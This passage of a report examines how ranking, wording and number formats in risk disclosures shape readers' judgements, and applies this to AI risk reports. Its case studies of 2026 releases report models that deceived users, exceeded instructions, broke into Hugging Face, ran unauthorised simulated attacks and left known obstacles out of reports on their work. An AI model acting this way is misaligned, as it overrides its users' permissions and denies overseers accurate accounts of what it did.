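A list of AI risks as long as RiskRAG's might mix serious hazards, such as a missed allergy, with trivial ones, such as clumsy sentences and slow loading times. If readers average the severity of the entries, each trivial one could lower the judged severity of the whole system. If the weights that fit the Xylopinol ratings also applied to a report with four serious hazards and 20 minor ones, the severity rating would fall from 5.85 to about 4.0, a far larger drop than any in the drug experiments. That estimate is extrapolated from a list of six items, and readers might ignore minor hazards once there were so many.

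None of the AI experiments described above tested this, because none compared a list of serious risks with the same list plus minor ones.

Readers may also respond differently to lists of AI risks. A patient imagines all the side effects in one body, while a hospital manager judges harms to many patients, staff and the hospital itself. Entries in an AI report are often whole paragraphs, which give readers more to think about than a short entry such as "dry mouth". A manager may also have to justify the decision to colleagues, and may compare reports side by side. In the Xylopinol experiment, each person saw only one list. Someone who saw both might have noticed that the longer list included everything in the shorter one.

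If dilution does occur, a company that listed every small fault along with its system's serious hazards would look safer than one that listed only the same serious hazards. A company could even pad its report on purpose. Regulators who ask for complete lists might then want minor hazards put in a separate section, so that readers could still find them without weighing them together with the serious ones.

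The author would still have to decide which hazards count as minor. The drug experiments classed side effects by severity. If the author did the same and bolded only the most severe hazards, this might prevent dilution but still lead the employer using the hiring assistant to neglect biased rejections, whose expected harm is nearly as high as that of a network shutdown.

Researchers could test dilution with AI reports fairly cheaply. They could show people a list of either four serious hazards of a hospital AI system or the same four plus eight minor ones, with the serious hazards in plain or bold type. With about 200 people in each of the four groups, they would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting dilution as large as that in the drug experiments. They would need nearly 400 per group to find out whether bold type cancels the dilution or just makes every list more alarming. They should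 also ask whether participants would approve the system, because the drug experiments leave that question mostly open.

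## Experiments on words and numbers for likelihood

A medicine leaflet may call a side effect "rare", and Anthropic calls one form of misalignment "very unlikely". Readers interpret such words as widely different probabilities. For improbable events, their estimates are usually much higher than the author meant, and they can be higher still when the harm is more severe. Putting a number next to the word helps, though people also react differently to "1 in 20" and "5 in 100".

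### The climate panel's words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, gives its likelihood words fixed meanings. For example, "very unlikely" means a probability below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the words that way. They showed 223 people at an American university 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability its authors had in mind.

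For 91 of these people, each sentence gave a percentage range next to the likelihood word. The other 132 saw only the word, though about half of them could look up the panel's definitions at any time. The table shows the median answers.

| Phrase | Panel's meaning | Word only | Word and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
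| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a range, the typical reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. One of the three "very unlikely" sentences contained a double negative, which might have led some people to answer backwards. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

The ranges reduced the share of answers that conflicted with the panel's meaning from 53% to 41%. The typical reader still put "very unlikely" at 17%, although the range given in the sentence was below 10%. Each person's figure was an average of three answers, so a single high answer could push it out of range. People may also have mixed in their own views. David Budescu gave Verma, Howgego and Padma this explanation for similar results in a later study, which they reported on for the news site SciDev.Net.

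That study collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that people in all 25 samples read the panel's words as closer to 50% than the panel intended. According to Verma and colleagues, 27% of people understood the words correctly without printed ranges and 40% with them. One of the panel's authors saw no need to change the wording, because policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to it. But people who misread a word usually don't know that they have, so they would have no reason to object.

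Misreading a probability distorts the expected harm much more for rare hazards than for common ones. Reading 95% as 86% makes the expected harm seem about a tenth smaller, while reading 5% as 33% makes it seem more than six times as large. If the employer with the hiring assistant used the panel's words without numbers, a data leak, at 4% a year, would be "very unlikely", and invented details, at 99%, would be "very likely". The leak's expected harm is about five times that of the invented details, but it would seem about 48 times as large to someone who read the words as the typical participant did.

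Budescu also recommends changing the definitions to match ordinary usage. In British and Australian samples, definitions based on how Americans use the words fitted about 40% of readers' answers, while the panel's own definitions fitted 26%. This change would suit AI reports less well, because ordinary readers use "very unlikely" for a wider range of probabilities than the panel does. The phrase would then distinguish even less clearly between a 1 in 20 hazard and a 1 in 10,000 one.

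### "Common" and "rare" in medicine

Readers of medicine leaflets overestimate rare events by even more. European guidelines reserve "rare" for side effects that 0.01% to 0.1% of patients get. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies and found that the average reading of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies. The lowest average is 70 times the guidelines' upper limit. For "common", the averages ranged from 34% to 71%.

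Andreadis and colleagues examined the preferences of 12 groups, and in 10 of them most people preferred numbers, either alone or with words. Doctors sometimes avoid numbers because they expect patients to prefer words.

A word can influence readers even when they also see the exact figure. In the experiment *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who read that a side effect was "very common" put its probability at 75% on average. Those who read "very common, 40 out of 100" put it at 54%, still 14 points too high.

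Putting the number before the word may help. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments in which people said which outcomes a phrase fitted. Given "unlikely" or "unlikely (20% chance)", they tended to pick outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it. Given "20% chance (unlikely)", their answers fell fairly evenly on both sides of the correct one. So a reader might put "unlikely" at 33% when asked for a number, yet think of things that never happen when asked for an example. An author who uses the word alone can't be sure whether it will alarm or reassure people.

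Numbers also protect an author's reputation. If "unlikely" means a 20% chance, one in five events described that way will happen. *When unlikely outcomes occur* reports that people's view of the forecaster changes least after such an event if the forecast was a number. An AI developer that called a hazard "very unlikely" could therefore lose more trust after an incident than one that gave a 5% chance.

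### Does a worse harm sound more likely?

The same word can suggest different probabilities for different events. One reason is the base rate, or how often an event normally happens. In *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, Patt and Schrag give the example of a "slight chance" of rain, which people interpret as a higher probability in London than in Madrid. Severe events are usually rarer than mild ones, so researchers who want to know whether severity itself affects how people interpret a word have to hold the base rate constant.

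In one experiment in Weber and Hilton's *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), students read that a doctor had used a phrase such as "slight chance" about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer, and estimated the probability the doctor had in mind. At first they gave lower estimates for more serious conditions. Once they knew that all the conditions were equally common, their estimates rose with severity but dropped when the conditions became life-threatening. Because of this drop, it is risky to assume that readers will think the worst AI hazards are the most likely.

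Patt and Schrag found the opposite of a severity effect. They divided 152 students among four versions of a weather forecast for Boston. Some students heard that a devastating hurricane was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" to hit the city, and most often put the chance at 1% to 10%. Others heard the same words about early snow flurries, and most often chose 10% to 33%. The remaining students played the forecaster and had to put a 10% chance into words. They tended to use stronger words for the hurricane than for the flurries. Patt and Schrag concluded that speakers exaggerate the likelihood of grave events and listeners correct for it. If so, readers would underestimate the worst hazards in a report that gives its likelihood words fixed definitions, because they would correct for an exaggeration that isn't there.

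But the students may have thought that hurricanes hit Boston less often than early snow does. Harris and Corner (2011) provided better evidence that severity itself raises the number people give, because they used the same event in both versions and changed only its consequences. According to *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024), the experiment described a rise in sea level as "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely", and people gave it a higher probability if it would make an island disappear than if high cliffs protected the island.

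### Tact or caution?

Politeness is one possible reason. A doctor who is sure that a patient will go deaf may say "possibly" to soften the news, and patients know this. Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, asked 810 people in France to imagine their family doctor saying they would "possibly" develop insomnia, and would "possibly" become deaf. The two conditions were about equally common in France. On average, people took "possibly" to mean a 67% probability for deafness and 59% for insomnia. Sixty per cent thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness, compared with 17% for insomnia. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was simply unsure about both, the gap disappeared (56% for deafness and 57% for insomnia).

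This result fits the politeness explanation well but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not assign people to see the doctor as tactful or unsure. Someone who already thought deafness was likely might have concluded for that reason that the doctor was being tactful. Bonnefon and Villejoubert also left out 131 people who considered insomnia the worse news, so the gap may be smaller in the whole population.

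Politeness can't explain every result either. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* describes an experiment in which people saw a grid with some cells representing bad apples and judged how likely a farmer's daughter was to pick a bad one at random. They gave a higher probability when the bad apples were fatally poisonous than when they were only sour. The participants had no bad news to soften and no vague words to interpret.

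Liefgreen and colleagues favour an explanation based on the consequences of mistakes. If someone underestimates the chance that an apple is poisonous, a child may die, whereas an overestimate wastes an apple. People may therefore overestimate the probability of grave harm, whether they are reading a probability or reporting one.

Researchers asked 363 weather forecasters and scientists in Southeast Asia to read the numerical likelihood of an event's impact and choose a cell on a risk matrix for the warning. The forecasters tended to choose a higher likelihood row for severe impacts than for minor ones, even when the stated likelihood was the same. But this effect appeared in the Philippines and not Indonesia in a pilot study, then in Indonesia and Vietnam and not the Philippines or Malaysia in the main study. In every country, forecasters who rated an impact as more severe also tended to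 rate it as more likely, though they could have raised both ratings because they wanted a stronger warning.

The bias could therefore affect an AI report's message twice, when experts choose "unlikely" over "very unlikely" because the hazard is terrible, and when someone reads the report. Tact probably has less influence in a public document than in a doctor's office, but a reader who suspects a company of playing down its risks might adjust "very low" upwards in much the same way.

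A number leaves less room for interpretation than a word, but context still affects how people interpret it. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, Windschitl and Weber had people read that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching mild malaria. Participants described the chance in stronger words when the destination was Calcutta than when it was Honolulu. According to Patt and Schrag, participants also later remembered a higher number for Calcutta.

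### Probability neglect

Even people who know the probability may give it little weight. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this "probability neglect" in 2002. He argued that strong emotions lead people to concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. He drew on experiments that the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee had published a year earlier. In one, students said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of getting a painful but harmless electric shock. These were the median amounts:

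| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the probability became 99 times as large, the price of avoiding the loss became 18 times as high, but the price of avoiding the shock rose by less than half. Sunstein also asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. On average, they offered less than three times as much when the risk was ten times as large.

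Emotion may not be the reason for this probability neglect. In 2010, McGraw, Shafir and Todorov pointed out that people can easily multiply $20 by a probability, but they can't multiply a shock. If they are right, an author might reduce the neglect by describing harms in countable units such as deaths or euros. In addition, the students only imagined the shock, and might have behaved differently if they had been about to receive one.

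Very small probabilities cause a related problem. Patt and Schrag cite research in which people treated such risks as either impossible or worth preventing, with little in between. Suppose a second check at a hospital cuts a patient's yearly chance of being harmed by a missed allergy from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Despite the tenfold reduction, a manager who thinks mainly of a dying patient may feel no safer, and one who already considered the risk negligible may see no reason to pay for the check.

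### "1 in 20" and "5 in 100"

Authors who give numbers have to choose a format. People tend to see a risk as larger when it is written as "1 in 20" than when the same risk is written as "5 in 100". Most studies of this "1-in-X effect" used imaginary situations. Pighin, Bogani and colleagues tested it with real money in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, which reports eight online experiments with 1,039 people in total.

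Each person received £1 and could either give up a few pence for certain or enter a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. In three of the experiments, participants first rated the chance of losing. In the other five, they simply chose, with these results:

| Description of the lottery | Certain loss | Chose the lottery ("1 in 20") | Chose the lottery ("5 in 100") |
|---|---|---|---|
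| Chance of losing | 5p | 60% | 75% |
| Number of losing tickets | 5p | 29% | 46% |
| Tickets, with a picture | 5p | 47% | 68% |
| Tickets, with a picture | 6p | 55% | 73% |
| Tickets, with a picture | 7p | 74% | 70% |

Across all eight experiments, the odds that someone chose the lottery were about 1.8 times as high with "5 in 100" as with "1 in 20" (95% interval 1.4 to 2.3). The average loss from the lottery was 5p, so neither choice was a mistake when the certain loss was also 5p. When the certain loss was 6p, the lottery was the better choice, but more people chose the certain loss when they saw "1 in 20".

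The effect disappeared at 7p, perhaps because the lottery's advantage had become obvious. But this may be due to chance, since Pighin and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect depended on the size of the advantage (p = 0.10). The sums were tiny, and the probability was always 5%. A manager deciding about an AI system has far more at stake and usually more time to think.

The format also affected people's confidence in their decisions in two of the five choice experiments. In the first, people who chose the lottery rated their confidence at 6.1 with "1 in 20" and 7.2 with "5 in 100". Both groups faced the same risk, so the lower rating does not mean that the "1 in 20" group understood it better.

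People can make the opposite mistake when they see two ratios side by side. If drawing a red jelly bean wins, they tend to prefer a tray with 30 red beans in 100 to one with 3 in 10, although the chance of winning is the same. Researchers don't yet know when each bias will prevail. An AI report can avoid much of this problem by using the same denominator for every hazard. "10 in 100,000" and "250 in 100,000" are easier to compare than "1 in 10,000" and "1 in 400", where the smaller risk has the larger denominator.

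### Do icon arrays improve decisions?

An icon array is a grid of small symbols, often 100, in which the coloured ones represent cases of harm. Many researchers recommend icon arrays because they help people understand some statistics. *Effects of icon arrays to communicate risk* (Price, Carlock and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the arrays also help people make good choices.

Students played a game in which they could try to defuse a bomb or pass. They won 10 points if they succeeded and lost more than that if the bomb exploded. The chance of an explosion was between 5% and 25%. With a 10% chance of losing 40 points, for example, a player who tried to defuse the bomb would gain an average of 5 points (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40). With a 10% chance of losing 140, the player would lose an average of 5. A perfect player would try only when the average result was a gain.

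In the first experiment, with 88 students, some saw percentages and others saw arrays with the red icons scattered. The second, with 113 new students, added arrays with the red icons grouped together. Neither kind of array significantly improved the choices. In every group, students' choices were worth an average of 21 to 31 points, compared with 125 for perfect play.

In the second experiment, scattering the icons made students more cautious, especially at the higher probabilities, but the students avoided good risks as well as bad ones. Scattering may have made the probabilities look higher. In a third experiment, 218 students briefly saw the arrays and estimated the percentage of red icons, and they gave higher estimates when the icons were scattered. Scattering the icons in an AI report could therefore make readers more careful without helping them tell a dangerous system from a safe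 one.

Price and colleagues leave open the possibility that icon arrays sometimes help. The game was hard, nobody saw an array and a percentage together, and arrays might be more useful for probabilities below 1%. But showing a 1 in 10,000 risk as one red icon would take 10,000 icons.

The lottery experiments with pictures also used icon arrays. In one, people who saw the array rated "1 in 20" and "5 in 100" as about equally likely, and their choices hardly differed. In another, which did not ask for a rating, the number format still changed people's choices. A picture may therefore correct people's judgement of a probability without always correcting their choices.

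### Grave hazards with vague likelihoods

An AI report that ranks hazards by severity often starts with those whose likelihood is hardest to estimate, so its first entry may pair a catastrophe with a phrase such as "very low likelihood". These experiments suggest that many readers would infer a higher probability than the author intended, probably more because of the vague wording than the severity of the hazard. Printing a numerical range lowered readers' typical estimate for "very unlikely" by 16 points, while their estimate for "possibly" was 8 points higher when it described deafness rather than insomnia. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different studies and phrases.

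Nobody appears to have tested this with AI risks. The experiments varied how bad the harm was, not its position on the page, so it is also unclear whether putting the catastrophe first would add anything. The order might matter mainly for readers who stop early.

An author who has an estimate can put the number before the word and state the period it covers. For the hiring assistant's network shutdown, where the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the author might write "between 0.025% and 2.5% a year (very unlikely)". Some readers may focus on the 2.5%, but they will know how uncertain the estimate is. If the author has no defensible number, "we cannot estimate how likely this is" would be more honest than "very low", which many readers will turn into a number.

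## What organisations do after reading ranked risks

AI companies have restricted, delayed and cancelled models after assessing their risks, but these decisions can't show how much the presentation of the risks mattered, because the worst hazards usually get the most alarming labels. If a hospital rejects a system whose report has "critical" in red at the top, an observer can't tell whether the managers responded to the label or to the hazard.

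Real decisions can still show which hazards organisations act on, and whether they say they followed a ranking.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and let them use it only for cybersecurity. It restricted the model largely because attackers could have used its ability to find and exploit flaws that software makers did not yet know about, including flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

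The model solved all 35 challenges in one set of hacking exercises on every attempt. It was also the first leading model to succeed in a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert more than ten hours. But the simulated network lacked many of the defences a real one might have, and the model failed a similar test on industrial control systems.

Anthropic's formal risk grades did not require the restriction. The system card grades four catastrophic risks before it turns to hacking, the hazard that prompted the restriction. Of the four, help with novel chemical or biological weapons received the highest grade, and Anthropic expected that risk to remain "low" even if it released the model to everyone. Anthropic states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks.

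The card doesn't estimate how likely misuse of the model is or how much damage it would do. Anthropic instead argued that broad access could speed up attacks, while access for defenders would help them find and fix flaws. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, describes this danger as much more specific than the concern over GPT-2, an earlier language model that OpenAI held back out of general caution because it did not know what effects the model would have.

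Anthropic says that experts on its staff write up their risk findings, colleagues read and comment on them, and its Responsible Scaling Officer decides how the findings change the company's view of catastrophic risk. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model. But the account of the release decision in the model's card omits who made the decision, what documents they read and which alternatives they rejected.

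The layout of the published card can't have caused the decision, because the card describes it as already made. Anthropic's staff had also been using an early version of the model since 24 February, so some of the people who made the decision may have known about the model's hacking ability long before anyone arranged the findings into chapters.

Anthropic later chose different release terms for newer models. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it offered Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, to the public. Better safeguards can therefore change a company's decision about releasing a model, even if the hazard is as severe as before.

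### OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and that it had gone beyond what people had asked without checking back with them.

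These hazards were closely tied to the model's main benefit. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. According to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. For example, a hospital might want an AI agent to keep trying when a booking fails, but not to use a doctor's password without permission.

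The cancellation doesn't seem to have followed from a capability threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. When OpenAI later assessed GPT-6.2 against these thresholds, it graded the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, but not in deception.

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities. It then expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. It released Astra in September but limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI slowed and restricted Astra's release because of the "critical" threshold,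 whereas its successor's cancellation resulted from a problem with no published threshold.

Even the August measures had more than one cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the evidence about Astra and an incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after that incident and restarted one large training run on 28 August, under new safety and security requirements. Outsiders can't tell how much the company would have done because of the threshold alone.

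| Model | Main hazard behind the decision | Role of a threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking | None required the restriction | Selected partners only |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hacking | Reached "Critical" | Phased release, with the strongest abilities restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding instructions | Fell short of an unpublished "bar" | No release |

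Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) noted that the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra were similar to those on Mythos. OpenAI and Anthropic both limited access because of the risk of hacking, although only OpenAI had a formal threshold for it. This suggests that the hazard mattered more than how each company classified it, but Anthropic's example may also have influenced OpenAI.

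It is unclear what "the bar" for GPT-6.1 was, because OpenAI appears not to have published a system card for the model or the scores it needed. According to its overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI already had a "blocking alignment evaluation" that a model had to pass before staff could use it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether that model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, and OpenAI may have used similar tests for GPT-6.1.

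OpenAI did not require its next release, GPT-6.2, to improve on every measure. According to OpenAI's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of noticing that it was being tested. OpenAI may have wanted new models to be about as well behaved overall as the previous one, although two models are too few to establish this.

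The reports also don't name who made the final decision on GPT-6.1. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns, and Jain explained the outcome publicly. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argues that governments should be able to assess such models, because companies have strong financial reasons to release them.

Events outside the assessment may also have pushed OpenAI towards cancelling the model or away from it. The week before the cancellation, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions. The cancellation also came a day before a White House meeting with AI executives. Jackson points out that cancelling a model just before OpenAI's developer conference would hurt the company, but also that investors had been reacting badly to safety concerns.

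The difficulty of acting probably mattered as well. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Customers could already use GPT-6 Astra. Holding back a new product is usually easier than withdrawing one that people rely on, so similar hazards can lead to different decisions.

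### Which software flaws to fix first

Software security offers much better data on ranking. Organisations know of far more flaws in their software than they can quickly fix, and researchers can later check which ones attackers used.

Many security teams rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, released version 4.0 in November 2023. The basic score depends on how much an attack could expose, change or block, and on how hard the attack would be, for example whether the attacker needs a password. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as "high" and scores of 9.0 or more as "critical". A flaw that is easier to exploit gets a higher score, but the basic score doesn't estimate whether anyone will exploit it. CVSS severity is therefore not quite the same as the severity of a harm, since it also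 reflects ease of attack.

FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each published security flaw in the next 30 days. It bases this estimate on past attacks and on information such as whether code for exploiting the flaw is publicly available. It does not account for how much damage an attack would do.

FIRST compared the two systems on 139,473 flaws published by October 2023. Attackers exploited 3,852 of them, about 3%, in the following 30 days.

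| Rule | Flaws to fix | Exploited flaws caught | Share of fixed flaws that attackers exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 57.4% (about 80,000) | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| Fix everything with an EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% (about 3,700) | 63.2% | 65.2% |

A team following the CVSS rule would fix about 25 flaws for each one that attackers exploited, compared with about 1.5 under the EPSS rule. However, the EPSS rule would miss about 1,400 exploited flaws, twice as many as the CVSS rule would. A team that could fix everything on the CVSS list would be better protected, but it would have to make about 100 extra fixes for each additional exploited flaw it caught.

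Few teams could fix everything on the CVSS list, because organisations typically fix between 5% and 20% of their known flaws in a month, according to FIRST. Suppose a team can fix 15% and its software has the same mix of flaws as FIRST's data. If it worked through the CVSS list in no particular order, it would finish about a quarter of the list and fix about 21% of the exploited flaws. With the EPSS rule, it could finish the whole EPSS list, fix 63% of the exploited flaws, and still have most of its time left.

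These results come from CVSS version 3 and EPSS version 3. FIRST released EPSS version 4 in March 2025, and it may perform differently. The comparison also depends on the chosen cut-offs, since a team could lower the EPSS cut-off from 10% to catch more flaws. It also counts only detected attacks. EPSS is also trained on detected attacks, so it may be worse at predicting undetected ones.

A flaw that is likely to be exploited may still matter little to a particular organisation. A hospital might have one flaw in its canteen's menu page and another in the system that stores patient records. EPSS might give the first a 20% chance of exploitation and the second 5%. The hospital should still fix the records system first if an attack on it would do more than four times as much harm. To rank flaws by expected harm, the hospital can take the likelihoods from EPSS, but it has to estimate the harm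 itself.

Organisations seem to respond to signs of priority. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), the security company Bitsight found that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix listed flaws, compared with 621 days for other flaws. But organisations might have fixed many of the listed flaws quickly without the list, because these flaws are more dangerous and often get more news coverage. US federal agencies also have to fix them by a deadline.

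CISA could measure the effect of the list itself by delaying the listing of some flaws at random and comparing how fast organisations fixed those flaws and the ones listed on time. That would be hard to justify when attackers were already using the flaws. Researchers could more safely give security teams the same information in different orders and see which flaws they fixed first.

### The order of risks in a prospectus

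Companies that sell shares or bonds to the public in the EU usually have to publish a prospectus, a document that describes the business and its risks. Unlike the main AI rules, Article 16 of the EU's Prospectus Regulation requires companies to put these risks in order. They must sort them into a limited number of categories and list the most material ones first in each. They must judge materiality by the probability of the risk and the expected size of its negative impact, which is close to ranking by expected harm. They may also grade each risk as low, medium or high.

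The rule doesn't say which category should come first, and this can change the order a lot. Suppose the employer with the invented hiring assistant put its four hazards into two categories, "fairness and accuracy" and "security":

| Category | Listed first | Listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and accuracy | Biased rejections (expected harm 180) | Invented details (49.5) |
| Security | Data leak (250) | Network shutdown (200) |

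The employer would have followed the rule in both categories, but someone reading from the top would see invented details, the hazard with the lowest expected harm, before the two with the highest. A writer could avoid this by ordering the categories by their worst hazard, or by starting with a short ranking of all the hazards. The ordering rules for drug side effects differ because they apply the second criterion only to break ties on the first.

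Article 16 also limits companies to risks that are specific to them or their securities. Investors learn more from a warning that all customer records are in one unencrypted database than from a warning that "cyberattacks could harm our business", which would fit almost any company. The same test would help with AI reports, since many model cards contain risk sections copied from other cards.

There is some evidence that investors respond to specific risk information. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (2016), Hope, Hu and Lu measured how often the risk sections of US companies' annual reports named particular people, places, organisations, dates and amounts. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk sections. Analysts also seemed better able to assess those companies' risks.

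These are correlations. A company with an unusual problem may have more specific risks to report, and its share price could react to the problem however the company described it. *Textual Risk Disclosures and Investors' Risk Perceptions* (Kravet and Muslu, 2013) has a similar limitation. When companies added sentences about risk to their annual reports, their share prices became more volatile, but a riskier business could have caused both changes.

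Neither study tested the order of the risks. Researchers could compare prospectuses from before and after the EU rules took effect in July 2019, but at that point companies also had to change which risks they described and how they grouped them.

Companies also rank their own risks, and they have reasons to rank them inaccurately. A company that wants to sell shares may want to rank an embarrassing risk low, while its lawyers may want to mention every risk in case an investor sues. AI developers face a similar conflict when they assess their own models. A rule for ranking risks works only if someone else can check the estimates behind the ranking.

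### When a ranking can guide resources

Security teams need a ranking because they have many flaws to fix and limited time. An AI developer with few safety engineers faces the same problem, and so does a hospital deciding which of twelve hazards to reduce first. Both should also consider the cost of each fix. If one measure prevents €10,000 of expected harm for €1,000 and another prevents €20,000 for €10,000, the first prevents five times as much harm per euro, even if it addresses a lower-ranked hazard.

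Release decisions depend more on a standard from outside the ranking than on the ranking itself. OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 after concluding that the model's behaviour was not good enough, without showing that deception was a greater danger than hacking or biological weapons.

A hazard may also matter at one stage of developing and releasing a model but not at another. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal use and external release separately. A model that tries to break out of its test environment is dangerous before anyone outside the company can use it, whereas misuse by customers becomes a problem mainly after release. Safety staff who use a single ranking for all three stages could focus on the wrong hazard.

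Software security practices that depend on repeated events are a poor guide to AI. FIRST could check its predictions against 3,852 exploited flaws in a single month. Anthropic and OpenAI made only a few major release decisions in 2026, and each involved a different model, set of safeguards and group of users. When a company withholds a model, nobody finds out how much harm the model would have done.

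Disputes about probability are also harder to settle for AI catastrophe than for security flaws. Two security analysts who disagree about a flaw can compare their track records on hundreds of others, but experts on AI catastrophe have no such record. If one expert estimates 0.1% and another estimates 10%, a developer has little evidence about which to use in a ranking.

EPSS learns from records of past attacks, and even good records could become outdated if more capable AI changes how attackers behave. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did far better in a later test based on the same kind of flaws, though the test left out some of the browser's normal defences. If attackers get tools like this, they may exploit flaws that used to be too difficult to be worth the effort, and a security team that relied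 only on old attack data would rank those flaws too low.
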